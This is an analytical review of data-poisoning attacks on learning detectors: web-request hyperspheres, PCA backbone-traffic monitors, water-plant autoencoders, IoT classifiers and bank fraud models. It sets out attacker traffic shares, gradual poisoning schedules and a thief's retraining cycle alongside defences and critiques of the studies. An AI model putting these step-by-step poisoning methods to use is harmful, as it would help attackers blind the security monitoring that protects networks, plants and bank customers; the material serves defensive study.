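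In the first test, the attacker controlled all the new data. The detector began with 250 legitimate requests and a radius that flagged only 0.1% of them. When it added a new point, it replaced the most similar stored one. The poisoning worked for all 20 exploits after the attacker had overwritten between 2% and 35% of the training points, or about 5 to 88 requests.

The centre moved only about half as fast as the simple constant-fraction formula predicts. An attacker has to send a real request, and there may be none that exactly matches the ideal boundary point, so the researchers had to use approximations. The theory assumes that the ideal point is always available, so it tends to overestimate the attacker.

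For the more realistic case of limited control, the researchers used 1,000 honest requests to measure how far outside the boundary each of the 20 exploits lay, then calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need to control to reach it. The table shows four of these exploits. The last column applies the shares to the institute's traffic of about 14,500 requests a day.

| Exploit | Distance outside the boundary | Attacker's share needed | Requests per day at the institute |
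|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow (nearest) | 0.058 radii | 5.5% | about 840 |
| PHP file inclusion | 0.097 radii | 8.8% | about 1,410 |
| HTTP tunnel | 0.160 radii | 13.8% | about 2,320 |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV (farthest) | 0.179 radii | 15.2% | about 2,600 |

Fifteen of the exploits needed a share between 13% and 15%, and the other five needed less than 10%. The paper's text gives a wider range of 5 to 20%. An attacker who can choose among exploits will prefer the one that needs the smallest share, so the lowest figure matters most to a defender.

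Kloft and Laskov argue that these shares would be exorbitantly expensive to reach on a highly visible site. That argument is reasonable for a site with millions of daily visitors, but much less reassuring for a server like the one they recorded, which received 840 requests a day, or about one every 100 seconds. The ceiling protects a detector in proportion to its legitimate traffic, so it gives small sites little protection.

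All 20 exploits were also very close to the boundary. One likely reason is that the scaling gives every request vector the same length, so no request can lie extremely far from the centre. At such short distances, it hardly matters whether the detector forgets old points. An attacker with full control needs 179 points to move a 1,000-point centre by 0.179 radii if the detector uses a fixed window, and 197 if it never forgets. The exponential growth in the number of points needed, which made the early result encouraging, becomes significant only at distances greater than any of these exploits required.

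Honest traffic made far more difference. When the attacker sends 16% of requests, just above the critical share for the farthest exploit, the formula predicts success after about 3,300 requests, about 535 of them from the attacker. Slightly below the critical share, the average displacement never becomes large enough for the attack to succeed.

### Halting updates when false alarms rise

The calculation so far assumes that every honest point enters the training data, even after the centre has moved. In reality, some honest points fall outside the ball as it moves. The detector flags these points and stops learning from them, so they no longer pull the centre back. The attacker's share of the accepted data then rises, which moves the ball farther and excludes more honest points.

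Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false positive rate. If the detector flags more than a fraction α of honest events, the operator stops the updates and restores an earlier, safe version of the centre. With this rule in place, the expected displacement is at most

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

which reduces to the earlier ceiling when α is zero. For an attacker with a 5% share, the ceiling rises from 0.053 radii to 0.058 if the operator tolerates 0.5% false positives, and to 0.080 at 2.5%. The tolerance also slightly lowers the share at which the guarantee ends. For the nearest web exploit, it ends at 5.0% of traffic instead of 5.5% when α is 0.5%.

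If α is too low, ordinary fluctuations keep the updates switched off almost permanently, but if it is too high, the attack can finish before the alarm goes off. To choose α, the researchers ran poisoning attacks that made up to about a quarter of the traffic malicious, recorded the highest false positive rate in 10,000 steps, and settled on 0.5%.

They then tested the predicted shares by running attacks against the farthest and nearest exploits. The WebDAV attack, with a predicted critical share of 15.2%, failed at 5%, 10% and 14% and succeeded at 16%. The WebAdmin attack, with a predicted share of 5.5%, failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. Both predictions were accurate despite the theory's many simplifications.

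These runs support the formula for the critical share, but none of them shows the halt stopping an attack. The halt may rarely stop one when the target is this close, because in a space with many dimensions most honest points lie nearly at right angles to the direction of the attack. Moving the centre by 0.18 radii takes it only about 1.6% farther from such a point on the boundary (√(1 + 0.18²) ≈ 1.016), so few honest requests may fall outside. The halt should be more useful against an attacker who needs to move the centre by a radius or more.

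To use a rule that stops learning when the false positive rate gets too high, an operator has to measure that rate. Kloft and Laskov used 500 requests known to be legitimate, so a rate of 0.5% corresponds to two or three requests. They suggest that a working system could hold back its training data, for example for 24 hours, until it has enough for a reliable estimate. Someone also has to establish which flagged events were legitimate, and a trusted test set goes out of date as traffic changes. Ordinary concept drift also raises the false positive rate, so the rule can stop learning when the detector needs to adapt.

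*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies the more general idea of restoring a safe version, for models trained on one task after another. In that setting, only the attacks that escape detection leave a lasting bias.

### When the ceiling holds

The most important assumption behind the ceiling is that honest data stays centred on the original average. A detector presumably keeps learning because honest data moves. Suppose the institute's honest traffic drifted 0.1 radii towards the WebDAV exploit. The attacker would then have to move the centre only the remaining 0.079 radii, which takes 7.3% of the traffic instead of 15.2%. Drift in the opposite direction would make the attack harder. In either case, the ceiling limits how far the attacker can pull the centre from current honest data, so a critical share calculated last year may no longer apply.

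The fixed radius also slows the attack. In the bank example, the limit rose in proportion to the average, so 39 payments could raise the average from €100 to about €670. If the bank had instead accepted anything up to €50 above the average, each payment would have added €5, and the average would have reached only €295. If the attacker makes two thirds of the payments and the rest are honest, the average can rise indefinitely under the proportional rule, but the expected average stops at €200 under the fixed margin. Kloft and Laskov warn that if a detector learns its radius from the data, an attacker can also poison the radius.

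They also assume that the first training set is clean. If it contains malicious points, the centre starts partway to the target. That error shrinks as clean data replaces the old points, but a radius chosen on contaminated data can remain too wide until somebody resets it.

A further condition is that the attacker's share of traffic stays constant from one incoming point to the next, but honest traffic varies by the hour. An attacker who sends 35 requests an hour to the institute's server accounts for about 5.5% of its average traffic. If honest traffic fell to a tenth of its average at night, the same 35 requests would be 37% of the total, which would raise the ceiling to almost 0.6 radii. With a window of only a few hours, the centre could move towards that ceiling before morning, while a window of several days would average the quiet hours with the busy ones.

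The false-positive result also requires honest data to be symmetric around the centre along the direction of the attack. Otherwise, losing honest points on one side, or returning to the safe version, could itself shift the average towards the target. Some kernels break this symmetry. The web tests matched the predictions closely, but they used the simplest kernel.

An attacker with full control can move the centre without limit because the accepted region moves with it. If the detector always compared new points with the original centre, every accepted point would lie inside the original ball, and so would their average. Even an attacker who supplied all the data could then move the centre by no more than one radius, but honest data could not move it farther either. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, analyze a similarly restricted attacker, who sees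 every update and adapts but has to choose each malicious point from a fixed set. For the same constant-fraction average, they compute an upper limit on the damage and use it to choose how much random noise to add as a defence, which trades some accuracy for robustness. The proofs for a single average do not automatically extend to detectors that define normal differently, such as those based on principal components (the main directions of variation in the data) or autoencoders (neural networks trained to reproduce their input).

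Assuming that the attacker knows the model errs on the side of caution, in some settings by a wide margin. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, attacked face recognition systems that update a user's stored profile, or template, with newly accepted images. Their attacker submitted a series of images that gradually bridged the gap between the attacker's face and the user's, until the system accepted both people. With full knowledge of the model, this worked in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts. An attacker relying on a surrogate model succeeded in only about 15% of cases. Lovisotto and colleagues also found that the malicious updates kept moving the template in a consistent direction, as the best attack on a centre does, and used this to distinguish them from a legitimate user's updates.

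## Poisoning network and industrial monitoring

Traffic on a large network rises every morning and falls every night, so the average load on one link is a poor guide to whether its current load is normal. A detector that learns how the loads on many links rise and fall together is more useful, and industrial plants monitor their sensors in a similar way. An attacker has to distort this joint pattern to corrupt such a detector. Kloft and Laskov's ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) limits how far an average can move, so it gives no guarantee for these detectors.

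### The usual pattern of backbone traffic

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector for Abilene, a backbone network that connected American universities. Abilene had 12 junctions, so its traffic consisted of 144 flows, one for each combination of entry and exit point. Operators can easily measure the total load on each link, but not the separate flows on it. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, may therefore be hard to see in the totals even if it is large relative to its own flow.

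The detector takes 54 load measurements every five minutes and applies principal component analysis, or PCA. This technique finds the directions in which the measurements vary most. One direction might represent the daily rhythm, with most links getting busier together. On Abilene, four directions accounted for most of the variation. The detector splits each new set of measurements into three parts:

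link loads = average + part explained by the four directions + residual

The detector raises an alert if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold. An ordinary busy morning leaves a small residual because the whole network follows the usual pattern. A flood in one flow leaves a large residual because it raises the load on only a few links, which doesn't fit that pattern.

A flood of size δ whose direction makes an angle φ with the space of normal variation adds a residual of length δ sin φ. At 90 degrees the whole flood appears in the residual. At 30 degrees only half of it does, so an attacker could send a flood twice as large for the same residual. At zero degrees the flood looks like normal variation. The attacker uses poisoning to rotate the learned pattern of normal variation towards the flow they plan to use.

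### One week of extra traffic

The attacker in these experiments controls a router or a group of customers' computers at the junction where the flood will enter. They can add traffic to the flow in advance, but cannot remove other people's traffic or falsify the load reports.

The added traffic has to fluctuate to rotate the pattern, because PCA subtracts the average before measuring variation, which cancels out any constant addition. The most practical method was to add traffic when the attacker's own link was busier than average, and to add more the busier it was. This exaggerates the flow's peaks, so PCA gives the flow more weight in the few directions it keeps.

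Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, trained the detector on one poisoned week of real Abilene traffic and tested it on the next. They simulated a flood in each flow during each five-minute interval, about 290,000 floods. They then tested slower attacks on artificial traffic. The table shows the main results. Added traffic is measured against the normal average load on the links the poisoned flow uses.

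| Attacker | Added traffic | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | none | 3.67% |
| Knows the current load on one link | 10% for one week | 28% |
| Knows the current load on one link | about 18% for one week | 50% |
| Knows all loads, including future ones | 10% for one week | 38% |
| Knows all loads, including future ones | 30% for one week | about 90% |
| Gradual attack | growing by 5% a week for three weeks | 50% |
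| Gradual attack | growing by 15% a week for three weeks | over 70% |

The all-knowing attacker is unrealistic, and the researchers included it to find the method's limits. The attacker who watches a single link is more plausible. By adding 10% extra traffic, this attacker became nearly eight times as likely to get a flood through. The researchers point out that such an attacker could try again five minutes later, although most failed attempts would raise an alarm.

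Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem, because with 20% extra traffic the detector's scores were on average only slightly better than chance at separating floods from ordinary intervals. In the 2008 study, using more than four directions did not help either.

### Three weeks instead of one

The operator retrains this detector from scratch every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding any intervals the detector flagged. The detector might flag a large burst of extra traffic, which would keep the burst out of the training data. The gradual attack avoids this by starting small, so that each retrained detector accepts a little more distortion than the last.

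The discarding rule offered little protection. When the load on the attacked links grew by 1%, 2% or 5% a week, the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic. At 15% a week, it rejected much more at first, but after about a month the rejection rate fell to the same level.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a companion paper, describes the gradual method as greatly reducing the volume of added traffic in return for a moderately longer attack. This is clearly true of the weekly increase, which is 5% instead of 18%, but less clear for the final level. The researchers scheduled the attack so that the average load on the attacked links grew by 5% each week. The earlier weeks serve to get the last one accepted, but three such increases compound to about 16%. That is close to the 18% needed in a single week, as one would expect if the detector learns only from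 the latest week.

A defender who compares each week with the previous one would therefore see increases of 5%, while one who compares with a month earlier would see the full 16%. Neither increase is proof of an attack, since ordinary growth in network traffic can be just as large.

The multi-week results are also less well supported than the one-week results, because they come from artificial traffic. The researchers had six months of Abilene data, but the traffic changed so much that the PCA detector did not work consistently from week to week, even without poisoning. They instead generated traffic with stable daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional anomalies, all fitted to one real week. They argue that stable traffic is the easiest case for PCA, so a failure there is strong evidence of a flaw. That is a good argument that the flaw exists, but it doesn't establish that three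 weeks would be enough on a real network. Ordinary changes in traffic could hide the attacker's additions or undo the rotation before the attacker is ready.

### A detector based on medians

The group's defence, also called ANTIDOTE, keeps the general design but changes how the detector measures variation. PCA finds directions with large variance, which is based on squared distances from the average, so a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median.

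The five readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of about 1.6 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the standard deviation jumps to about 40, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. Measuring spread by the median absolute deviation therefore keeps a few extreme readings from making a direction look important.

No simple formula gives the best directions under this measure, so ANTIDOTE searches a grid of angles and refines the most promising ones. It also replaces the standard alert threshold, which assumes that the residuals follow a bell curve. The real residuals included more large values than a bell curve predicts, and the standard threshold badly underestimated their spread. The new threshold uses a heavier-tailed distribution, which the researchers again fitted with medians.

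On clean data, ANTIDOTE had nearly the same false positive and false negative rates as ordinary PCA. On poisoned data, it had much lower rates of both, rejected more of the contaminated traffic and protected nearly all the flows. In one example with 35% poisoning by an all-knowing attacker, PCA's main direction shifted sharply towards the target flow, while ANTIDOTE's shifted noticeably less.

It matters most to an operator, who may go for years without being poisoned, that the defense does not worsen performance on clean data. But medians protect best against a minority of extreme readings. An attacker has to control half the readings to push a median absolute deviation arbitrarily far, but a patient attacker can still shift it somewhat by making modest changes to many readings.

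### Rebuilding sensor readings

PCA works like compression. It reduces 54 link loads to four numbers, rebuilds the loads from them and flags whatever it rebuilds badly. An autoencoder does the same with a neural network, which can learn more complicated relationships. Engineers train it on normal readings from a plant, so it learns, for example, that a tank's level rises when the inlet valve is open and the pump is off. If the level falls under those conditions, the rebuilt reading will not match the real one.

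The detectors in this research measure the largest mismatch on any sensor at each moment. To avoid false alarms from brief spikes, they raise an alert only if that mismatch stays above a threshold throughout a short window. With a threshold of 0.2, a window with mismatches of 0.25, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.40 would not trigger an alert, because the third is too small.

In an industrial control system, a small computer called a programmable logic controller reads the sensors and operates the pumps and valves. Suppose an attacker has taken over a water-level sensor and reports that a full tank is nearly empty. The controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. An unpoisoned autoencoder should flag the reported level because it doesn't fit the other readings. The attacker can try to prevent this by first reporting smaller errors, each just small enough to avoid an alert, while the plant retrains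 the autoencoder on all readings that did not cause one.

These autoencoders process overlapping sequences, so a false value appears in several of them and has to be consistent with the readings before and after it. The attacker therefore cannot change just one reading, and each poisoning sample is a whole stretch of signal, usually covering at least one normal cycle.

### Two conclusions about the same water plant

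Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, concluded that autoencoders resist this kind of poisoning better than image classifiers or malware detectors do. They used recordings from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore built for security experiments. The data covers seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. They selected ten attacks that falsified sensor readings and tried to find poisoning samples that would make the detector classify those attacks as normal.

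The simpler of two poisoning methods moved step by step from an acceptable signal towards the planned attack, taking smaller steps whenever the detector raised an alert. The other calculated how each change to the poisoning data would affect the retrained network. Neither method could hide any of the ten attacks at full strength.

The researchers then weakened the attacks. Four of the ten became possible when the detector monitored only two sensors. One of the four had never exceeded the alert threshold, and it failed under a stricter one. The other three failed once the detector monitored two more related sensors. Kravchik and Shabtai wrote that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated", and suggested that an attacker has little room because the laws of physics tie a plant's readings together.

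Ten months later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) published working poisoning attacks in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They selected seven of the same ten attacks. When the autoencoder processed sequences of two readings, the simpler method hid all seven, using 1 to 11 poisoning samples each. With sequences of 30 readings, it hid six, using 5 to 39 samples.

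| | *Can't Boil This Frog* | The 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Attack data | Ten recorded attacks | Seven of the ten, re-created on clean recordings |
| True readings during the attack | Unknown | Known |
| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Complete | Complete |
| What the attacker can falsify | Sensor readings, before they reach the controller and the detector | The same, limited to one sensor |
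| When the search stopped | When the steps became negligible | The same, or after 300 rounds |
| Attacks hidden at full strength | None | All seven with short sequences, six with long ones |

The two studies assume almost the same attacker access, so that cannot explain the difference. The attack data probably matters more. The recordings used in the first study contain only the false readings, so the researchers did not know what the sensor would have shown without the attack. They had to start their poisoning from the false signal and work backwards to something the detector would accept. The second study applied the same kinds of falsification to clean data, so the poisoning could start from the true readings. A real attacker who controls a sensor would know its true readings, so the second setup is more realistic in this respect.

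The recorded attacks also included many false readings far outside the range of the training data. In one attack, the reported water level was 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. In both studies' experiments with artificial signals, it was harder to poison a detector into accepting values beyond the normal peak than unusual values within the normal range.

Differences in the signals tested explain part of the conflict between the studies. But two of the attacks, which falsified the level of the first tank, involved the same four measurements in both studies: the tank's level, its inflow, a valve and a pump. Even a weakened version of each attack failed in the first study, while the simpler method in the second study hid both attacks at every sequence length. The earlier failure therefore reflects the limits of that particular search more than the strength of the detector.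 A failed search cannot show that no successful poison exists, and the general claim that these detectors are hard to manipulate was too strong.

Kravchik and colleagues still credited the detectors with some "inherent robustness". Many attacks required more poisoning data than there was training data, which would give staff time to notice and the plant time to change. On artificial signals, they found that an attacker with unlimited time could hide almost any attack. The main exception was attacks with values outside the network's fixed output range, which no amount of poisoning could make it reproduce.

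They also tested three ways to make the attack harder:

- **A lower alert threshold.** Many attacks then needed more samples, and some failed. On the SWaT data, the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false positives.
- **Longer sequences.** These usually required more poisoning. The F1 score for detecting attacks in general fell slightly, from 0.846 for single readings to between 0.82 and 0.83 for sequences of 10 to 40.
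- **Two detectors with different sequence lengths.** In one test on artificial signals, an attack needed 8 samples against one detector and 5 against the other, but 62 against both together.

The last result is promising because 62 is far more than the sum of the separate requirements. But it comes from a single pair of detectors on artificial signals, and the attacker used only the simpler method.

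### When the plant reacts

Unlike a recording, a working plant responds to false readings. If an attacker reports that a tank is slightly emptier than it is, the controller may pump in more water. The flow meter then registers the extra water and the true level rises, so the attacker has to adjust the next false reading. Small errors meant only to retrain the detector can therefore disturb the plant and expose the attack.

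In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) used a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant model that control engineers often use for testing. They developed a five-step version of the simpler attack for plants that react, which needed two additional neural networks to make predictions. They report that the simulation exposed difficulties that do not arise with recorded data. The additional networks reflect these difficulties, because an attacker has to anticipate both the detector's next update and the controller's response.

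A simulated plant provides better evidence than a recording, but the simulation's designers decide how the controller responds and how much the sensors fluctuate. The simulation also has no operators who might check the tank in person.

### Classifiers for connected devices

Some network detectors learn from labelled examples and update after every record rather than weekly. In *Online AutoML* (October 2026), Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang tested five such classifiers on IoTID20, a dataset of traffic from smart-home devices. In one set of experiments, they flipped the labels of a random share of the training records. In another, they left the labels correct but altered every feature by up to 10% of its range.

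Their defence, adversarial training, added an example to each update and corrupted it by the same method as the attack. The table gives accuracy under label flipping, with and without this defence.

| Classifier | Undefended: no poisoning | 40% flipped | 100% flipped | Defended: no poisoning | 40% flipped | 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
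| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 70.3% |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 5.8% | 12.3% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Streaming random patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 5.5% | 11.2% | 15.3% | 90.6% |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 5.8% | 42.9% | 29.6% | 54.3% |

The two Hoeffding trees' apparently perfect resistance to 40% poisoning is misleading, as is the defence's apparent rescue of streaming random patches when every label is wrong. The figures 94.2% and 5.8% add up to 100%, and the trees' other scores match those of a classifier that gives every record the label of the larger class. Such a classifier has learned nothing about attacks. Flipping 40% of the labels doesn't change which class is larger, so the classifier's output and accuracy stay the same, but flipping all of them reverses its output.

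The defence has a related problem, because with only two labels, flipping a flipped label restores the correct one. If the defence flips the label of each extra example, the model receives every record once with the right label and once with the wrong one, whether the attacker has flipped all the labels or none. This would explain why the results look so arbitrary. With the defence, streaming random patches reached 90.6% accuracy when every label was wrong, but only 11.2% with no attack. Switching on the defence as a precaution would have sharply reduced accuracy for four of the five classifiers.

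The results for altered features are less dramatic but also erratic. Without the defence, the accuracy of leveraging bagging fell from 89.4% to 60.7% when 40% of the records were altered, but was 94.2% when all of them were. At the 40% rate, the defence raised the accuracy of leveraging bagging from 60.7% to 90.4% but reduced that of the Hoeffding tree from 90.5% to 71.8%. Nwokoye and colleagues plan repeated runs and significance tests, which are needed to separate real effects from chance.

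They also checked whether a drift detector's alarms coincided with poisoned records. In the 40% test with leveraging bagging, 1 of 24 alarms did. Under label flipping, none did for any classifier. Staff may learn from such an alarm that something has changed, but they could not use it to find the records to remove.

The study corrupted random records at a fixed rate, so its attacks were not gradual. The lowest rate in its main results was 40%, a larger share of records than most outsiders could supply. An attacker who picked the records carefully might do more damage with fewer.

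### Baselines of normal behaviour on computers

Security teams also keep baselines of what people and programs normally do, such as when an employee logs in, how much they download, and which programs start which others. Someone who controls an account can gradually shift its baseline. For example, an employee who plans to copy a database could download slightly more each week until a large download looks routine.

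An attacker can also poison a baseline shared by many computers. The security company F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes a system where each computer counts how often one program starts another, and a central model combines the counts. Rare pairs of programs look suspicious. A compromised computer can report many other rare pairs unrelated to the planned attack, which lowers the thresholds for what counts as rare.

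For example, suppose the system flags the rarest 1% of 1,000 combinations, and the attacker's combination is the eighth rarest. If the attacker reports 200 invented combinations that are rarer still, the system flags the rarest 12 of 1,200. All 12 are decoys, and the attacker's combination is now 208th. The attacker doesn't need to make the planned behaviour look common, so a defender who watches for a sudden rise in a suspicious combination would miss the poisoning. F-Secure's proposed defences include checking each computer's report and discarding any that look poisoned before they reach the central model.

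### From experiments to a live monitoring centre

The network and water plant experiments are good evidence that a detector can learn to accept an attack even if it discards everything it flags. They are much less useful for estimating how often such poisoning would work against a particular operator.

One reason is that the detectors may work less well in practice. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues examined a week of traffic from the Abilene and Geant backbones and found PCA difficult to tune for practical use. Rubinstein and colleagues chose their two test weeks because the detector missed the fewest floods then. If a detector already misses a third of attacks, its operator has less to lose from poisoning and an attacker has less reason to spend three weeks on it.

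The tests also simulated every flood at the same volume, although what counts as abnormal differs between a quiet flow and a busy one. This is reasonable for comparing PCA with ANTIDOTE, since both faced the same floods. But the 50% figure is an average over all flows, and the rate for any one flow could be very different.

In the water plant experiments, the attacker knew the detector's parameters and its retraining schedule. Kravchik and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems. They add that an attacker who doesn't know the schedule could space the poisoning samples further apart than the longest plausible interval between updates. This would lengthen the attack. If the plant retrained every week but the attacker waited a month between samples, 30 samples would take two and a half years instead of about seven months, and the plant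 might replace the sensor in that time.

A live centre also has information that the experiments leave out, such as maintenance records, separate equipment alarms and analysts' knowledge that a pump is being repaired. Some of this information would expose an attack, but some would make the attacker's changes look innocent. To measure the risk more directly, a centre could copy its live data, poison only the copy and retrain a duplicate detector on it for several months. This test would include real drift and the centre's own retraining rules without endangering the network. For a plant, the test would still leave out the controller's response to false readings, so engineers would have to combine it with a simulation.

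## Bank fraud models retrained on the frauds they missed

Bank fraud classifiers learn from labelled payments, so an attacker can poison them more directly than detectors that learn what is normal for a network or a water plant. If a classifier misses a fraud and nobody disputes it, the bank records the payment as genuine and trains the next version of the model on it. The 2020 Milan study of evasion suggested that thieves might exploit this deliberately. In 2023, Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated eight weeks of such attacks on six detectors in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*. The simulated thieves stole large sums, but the results don't show how much the retraining contributed.

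### How one missed fraud leads to a larger one

The thief has already taken over some customers' online accounts, for example through phishing or malware, and can see their past payments. The attack then runs in a cycle:

1. The thief plans transfers that resemble the victim's usual ones in size and timing, and tests each plan on a surrogate model. If the surrogate flags a transfer, the thief lowers the amount or drops the plan.
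2. The thief submits the remaining transfers. The bank's software adds summaries of the customer's recent payments, and the detector scores the result.
3. If the detector flags a fraud, the bank puts the account on hold and the thief loses that victim. Otherwise the bank stores the fraud as a genuine payment.
4. The bank retrains the detector on its stored payments, including the frauds it missed. The thief then returns to the remaining victims with larger frauds.

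The thief chooses the number, amounts and timing of the transfers. The bank assigns the labels and computes features such as the average payment over the past month, so the thief can influence both only indirectly. Many poisoning experiments let the attacker edit training records or their labels, but here the thief can get a false label into the training data only by getting a fraud past the current detector.

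Every poisoned record in this attack is therefore also a successful evasion. *AdvBench*, Biarese's master's thesis from the same university, makes the same point about any fraud detector that retrains periodically. The overlap makes it hard to tell how much damage comes from evasion and how much from the changed model.

### A simulated bank with thirty victims

The researchers started with 470,950 genuine transfers by 58,504 customers of an Italian bank, made between October 2014 and February 2015. They added a small set of transfers that included real frauds, then used a procedure that banking experts had validated to generate synthetic frauds, bringing the fraud rate to about 1%.

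Five of the six detectors each used one method: logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, XGBoost or a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. The sixth, which the researchers call active learning, combined the random forest with an autoencoder. Each detector caught between 90% and 94% of ordinary frauds in the last two months of the data, a period with about 170,000 transfers.

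In each simulation, the thief attacked 30 randomly chosen customers during those two months, while the bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks. The researchers tried three plans, from a cautious one to a greedy one that went for quick gains. They also varied what the thief knew:

- With no knowledge of the detector, the thief had only some of the victims' past payments and had to guess everything else.
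- With partial knowledge, the thief also knew which features the detector used and when it retrained.
- With full knowledge, the thief had an exact copy of the detector.

A thief without full knowledge built the surrogate from the same bank's payments in 2012 and 2013. The researchers ran each combination three times and averaged the results.

Each retraining of the detectors added the newest payments to the existing data and gave older ones slightly less weight. Under the researchers' formula, a payment loses half its weight after about four months, which is the length of the whole dataset. Because older payments keep so much weight, poisoning should be harder, as with Kloft and Laskov's averages.

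### Few frauds, large thefts

A thief with no or partial knowledge stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on the detector and the plan. The detectors eventually protected 53% to 91% of the victims, but often only after the thief had taken some money. A thief with full knowledge lost no victims and stole up to €1,029,231. The table shows the ranges across the three plans when the bank retrained every two weeks.

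| Detector | Genuine payments flagged | Victims protected (thief has no knowledge) | Stolen with no knowledge | Stolen with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | 83–88% | €47,000–63,000 | €213,000–328,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | 87–91% | €42,000–65,000 | €265,000–347,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | 71–72% | €147,000–265,000 | €363,000–468,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | 58–70% | €231,000–300,000 | €362,000–871,000 |
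| Neural network | 4.6% | 54–62% | €218,000–309,000 | €461,000–555,000 |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | 57–67% | €187,000–350,000 | €836,000–1,029,000 |

The thief's perfect record with full knowledge follows from the design, since the thief submitted only frauds that an exact copy of the detector had already passed. The share of planned frauds that passed the copy is more informative. It was only 2–3% for the random forest and 18–29% for the support vector machine, so a thief had to try many more plans to get one past the random forest.

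Partial knowledge did not consistently help the attacker. It increased the amount stolen when the bank used the random forest under every plan, to a maximum of €105,473, but reduced the amount stolen when the bank used XGBoost under two of the three plans. The 2020 study had also found that knowing the bank's features helped little.

These thefts required very few frauds. Paladini and colleagues report the accepted frauds as a share of all payments in a row labelled "Poisoning Rate (10⁻⁴)", with entries such as 135.20%. Multiplying that entry by the 10⁻⁴ in the label gives about 0.0135%. In a dataset of some 476,000 payments, that is 64 frauds, which brought in a little under €1,000 each. Misreading the entry as 1.35% would give more than 6,400 frauds against 30 victims, worth less than €10 each.

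When the fraudsters lacked full knowledge, their accepted frauds made up between 0.011% and 0.024% of all payments, or about 55 to 114 frauds per simulation. With full knowledge, the share was at most 0.043%. Lunghi and colleagues had judged it extremely hard for fraudsters to inject enough payments to affect a bank's training. Either these few frauds did substantially change the models, which would make that judgement wrong, or the thefts had another cause.

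### Random forest against support vector machine

Under the greedy plan with no knowledge, the thief took €65,107 from the bank with the random forest and more than five times as much, €349,876, from the bank with the support vector machine. The random forest protected 91% of the victims and the support vector machine protected 57%. A bank might choose a random forest based on these results.

However, the random forest flagged 7.3% of genuine payments, while the support vector machine flagged 4.4%. The table lists the detectors from most to fewest genuine payments flagged, and thefts in the no-knowledge attacks rise almost steadily down the list. Much of the random forest's advantage may therefore come from flagging more payments, which other models would also do if a bank lowered their thresholds.

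Ventura's master's thesis, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, found nearly the opposite ranking. It tested a stronger version of Monti's original attack on eight detectors, with 15 victims. In the four main tests where the attacker had no knowledge of the detector, losses through domestic transfers were €491,000 to €829,000 with the support vector machine, the smallest of any detector in three of the tests, and €1.5 million to €4.8 million with the random forest. But this time the support vector machine flagged 17.7% of genuine payments and the random forest only 1.5%. Ventura also attributes the support vector machine's resistance to its many false alarms.

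The alarm rate does not fully explain the losses. Ventura's neural network flagged only 0.04% of genuine payments and still allowed smaller losses than the random forest in all four tests. A fair comparison would require setting every detector to flag the same share of genuine payments. Accuracy in an ordinary test is also a poor guide to losses under attack. Ventura's active-learning detector was the best of the eight at separating ordinary frauds from genuine payments, yet a thief with full knowledge stole more than €10 million from the bank that used it.

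### How much did retraining contribute?

Paladini and colleagues did not run the attack against a detector that never retrains, so their results don't show how much of the money a thief would have stolen from accounts protected by an unchanged model.

Evasion alone could explain many of the missed frauds. In the 2020 study, whose detectors did not retrain, 60–63% of the disguised frauds got past the random forest and 85–89% got past the neural network when the thief knew nothing about the detector. In the 2023 study, with retraining, the figures were 49–62% and 75–83%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the later detectors raised more alarms and the frauds differed in size, but they show no sign that retraining made evasion easier.

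Shifts in customers' profiles are another possible cause. The bank's software computes a customer's features from past payments classified as genuine, including any frauds the detector missed. All six detectors shared 20 features, and 17 of them, such as the total sent to the same recipient in the past week, summarise the customer's earlier payments. An accepted fraud can therefore make the next one look less unusual even if the model never changes, much as small payments raised the spending limit in the earlier example of a stored profile.

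The thefts also grew from week to week, by an average of 21% to 128% when the thief lacked full knowledge. That growth is weak evidence of poisoning, because the thief planned to try larger amounts after every update, so thefts would rise against any detector that didn't stop them.

Selection could make an unchanged detector appear to weaken, because accounts drop out once it catches a fraud on them. Suppose that disguised frauds always pass on 12 of the 30 accounts and have an even chance on the other 18, and that the thief tries one fraud per account in each round. In the first round, 70% of the frauds pass on average. The bank puts the nine accounts where it caught a fraud on hold, leaving the thief with 21. About 79% of frauds then pass in the second round, and about 86% in the third.

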